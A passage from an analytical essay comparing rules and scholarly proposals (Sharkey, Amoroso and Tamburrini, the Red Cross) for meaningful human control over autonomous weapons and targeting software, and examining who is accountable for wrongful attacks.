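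The rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Binding? | Covers decision support? | Time to decide | Evidence | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | On US forces | No | No minimum | Clear controls and status display | Weapon must stop or ask only at the limits of its mission |
| Senate draft | Only if enacted | Possibly | No minimum | Monitoring data and records | Not settled |
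| Law of armed conflict | Yes | Yes | Whatever is feasible | Everything feasible to verify the target | Doubt counts against attacking |
| Political Declaration | No | Yes | No minimum | Training on the system's limits | Not settled |
| UN draft, December 2025 | No | No | No minimum | Understandable displays and training | Not settled |

### A fixed level or flexible judgement

None of these rules requires a particular level of automation, though Sharkey thinks they should. He considers approval before action unacceptable because people come to trust the machine's answer and stop looking for evidence against it, and a short veto window makes this worse.

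His examples are weaker than his argument. As evidence against relying on approval, he cites an experiment by Cummings on redirecting Tomahawk missiles. If this is the one with the shaded circles, its participants chose from a ranked list instead of being asked to approve one proposal. The airline pilots who consented to actions they did not understand would be better evidence. For the veto, he cites both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, although the crew that hit the British Tornado apparently decided to fire.

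Sharkey also sets five conditions for meaningful control. A commander or operator should be fully aware of the target area when the attack starts, be able to notice and react to changes, be mentally engaged, have enough time to deliberate, and be able to stop the attack quickly. These conditions do not always match his levels of control. An officer who approves one nominated building after studying new satellite pictures for half an hour, and can recall the aircraft, might meet all five. An officer who picks from a list of ten in 20 seconds would not, although Sharkey's scale ranks choosing from a list above approval. The conditions are the better guide because they deal directly with time and evidence.

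The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini belong to the same campaigning group as Sharkey but reject a single level of human control for every weapon. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, they start from a strict general rule, under which a person selects the target without a program's help or chooses from several that a program suggests. Governments could then agree on exceptions based on the mission, the place and how the weapon behaves.

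| Situation | Control that might suffice |
|---|---|
| Anything without an agreed exception | A person selects, or chooses from alternatives |
| Planned attack on targets already known and mapped | Approval before action |
| Search for new targets where a person has confirmed that no civilians are present | Approval before action |
| Defence of occupied sites or vehicles, as with Phalanx or Iron Dome | Veto |
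| Weapons that loiter, swarm or learn | A strong reason for the stricter levels |
| No human involvement after activation | Never enough |

This fits the arithmetic of defaults fairly well, but the exception for defence also needs a condition about location, because the same ship may be alone at sea one day and under a civil air route the next. Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme allows such a condition.

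Their exception for planned attacks is harder to defend. They would accept approval in those cases because people have already made the targeting decision during planning. The school in Minab was on a map and on a list, and whoever planned the strike apparently used outdated information. For planned attacks, how recently somebody checked the record matters more than whether the officer chooses or approves the target.

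Governments that prefer flexible judgement object to putting levels of human control in writing. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control matters but that each state should decide its form, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States, among others, consider existing law sufficient. A serious reason for this position is that one rule would have to cover both a strike on a house and a ship's defence against a salvo. A rule strict enough to protect the people in the house would leave the ship defenceless.

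However, that is an argument against requiring one level of human control for everything, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions already address most of it. Flexibility without stated conditions also makes it hard for an investigator to show that an officer's judgement fell short, because "appropriate" could mean five seconds or half an hour.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can stop being military targets before the weapon strikes. The paper's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use. A tank's status seldom changes, so a decision to attack it stays valid for longer.

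These proposals cover only weapons. The Red Cross has not sought a comparable ban for decision support. Its general position is that software should help people make the judgements the law requires, without replacing them. Limiting the types of target would offer little protection in decision support, since an outdated record can list a school as a barracks.

### Who answers for a wrongful attack

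A rule that keeps a person in the decision also provides someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Patriot tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown came close to being one when an Army board recommended a reprimand.

Amoroso and Tamburrini worry about the opposite outcome, in which nobody is responsible. After a wrongful attack by an autonomous weapon, the commander, the programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed the weapon could each say that they played only a small part and could not have predicted its behaviour. A criminal court needs proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness, and it might not find that proof against any of them.

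The GGE on LAWS draft takes the usual position that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and states that countries must ensure individual accountability through a chain of command. This principle is right, but it does not identify which person is responsible. The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented, so it is little help if a misinformed crew committed no crime. A state may still owe compensation for violations by its armed forces, even when no individual is guilty.

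An inquiry into a wrongful attack can ask who could have foreseen the error. In the veto-window model, operators fail to stop about half of wrongful attacks during a 10-second countdown. The operator cannot tell which countdowns involve a mistake, but whoever set their length could have learned the failure rate from trials. A commander who knows those results and still switches on the system near a civil air route has taken a risk that an inquiry can examine. So has an officer who lets the number of nominations quadruple without adding reviewers, or a developer who knows that the software misclassifies tracks and does not tell the crews.

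Operators remain responsible for what they could have checked in the time they had. The air defence officer on the Vincennes had a display that showed the Airbus climbing and did not look at it. An analyst who sees only a label and coordinates has no such display, so any inquiry into that analyst's mistake should begin with the people who decided what the file would contain.
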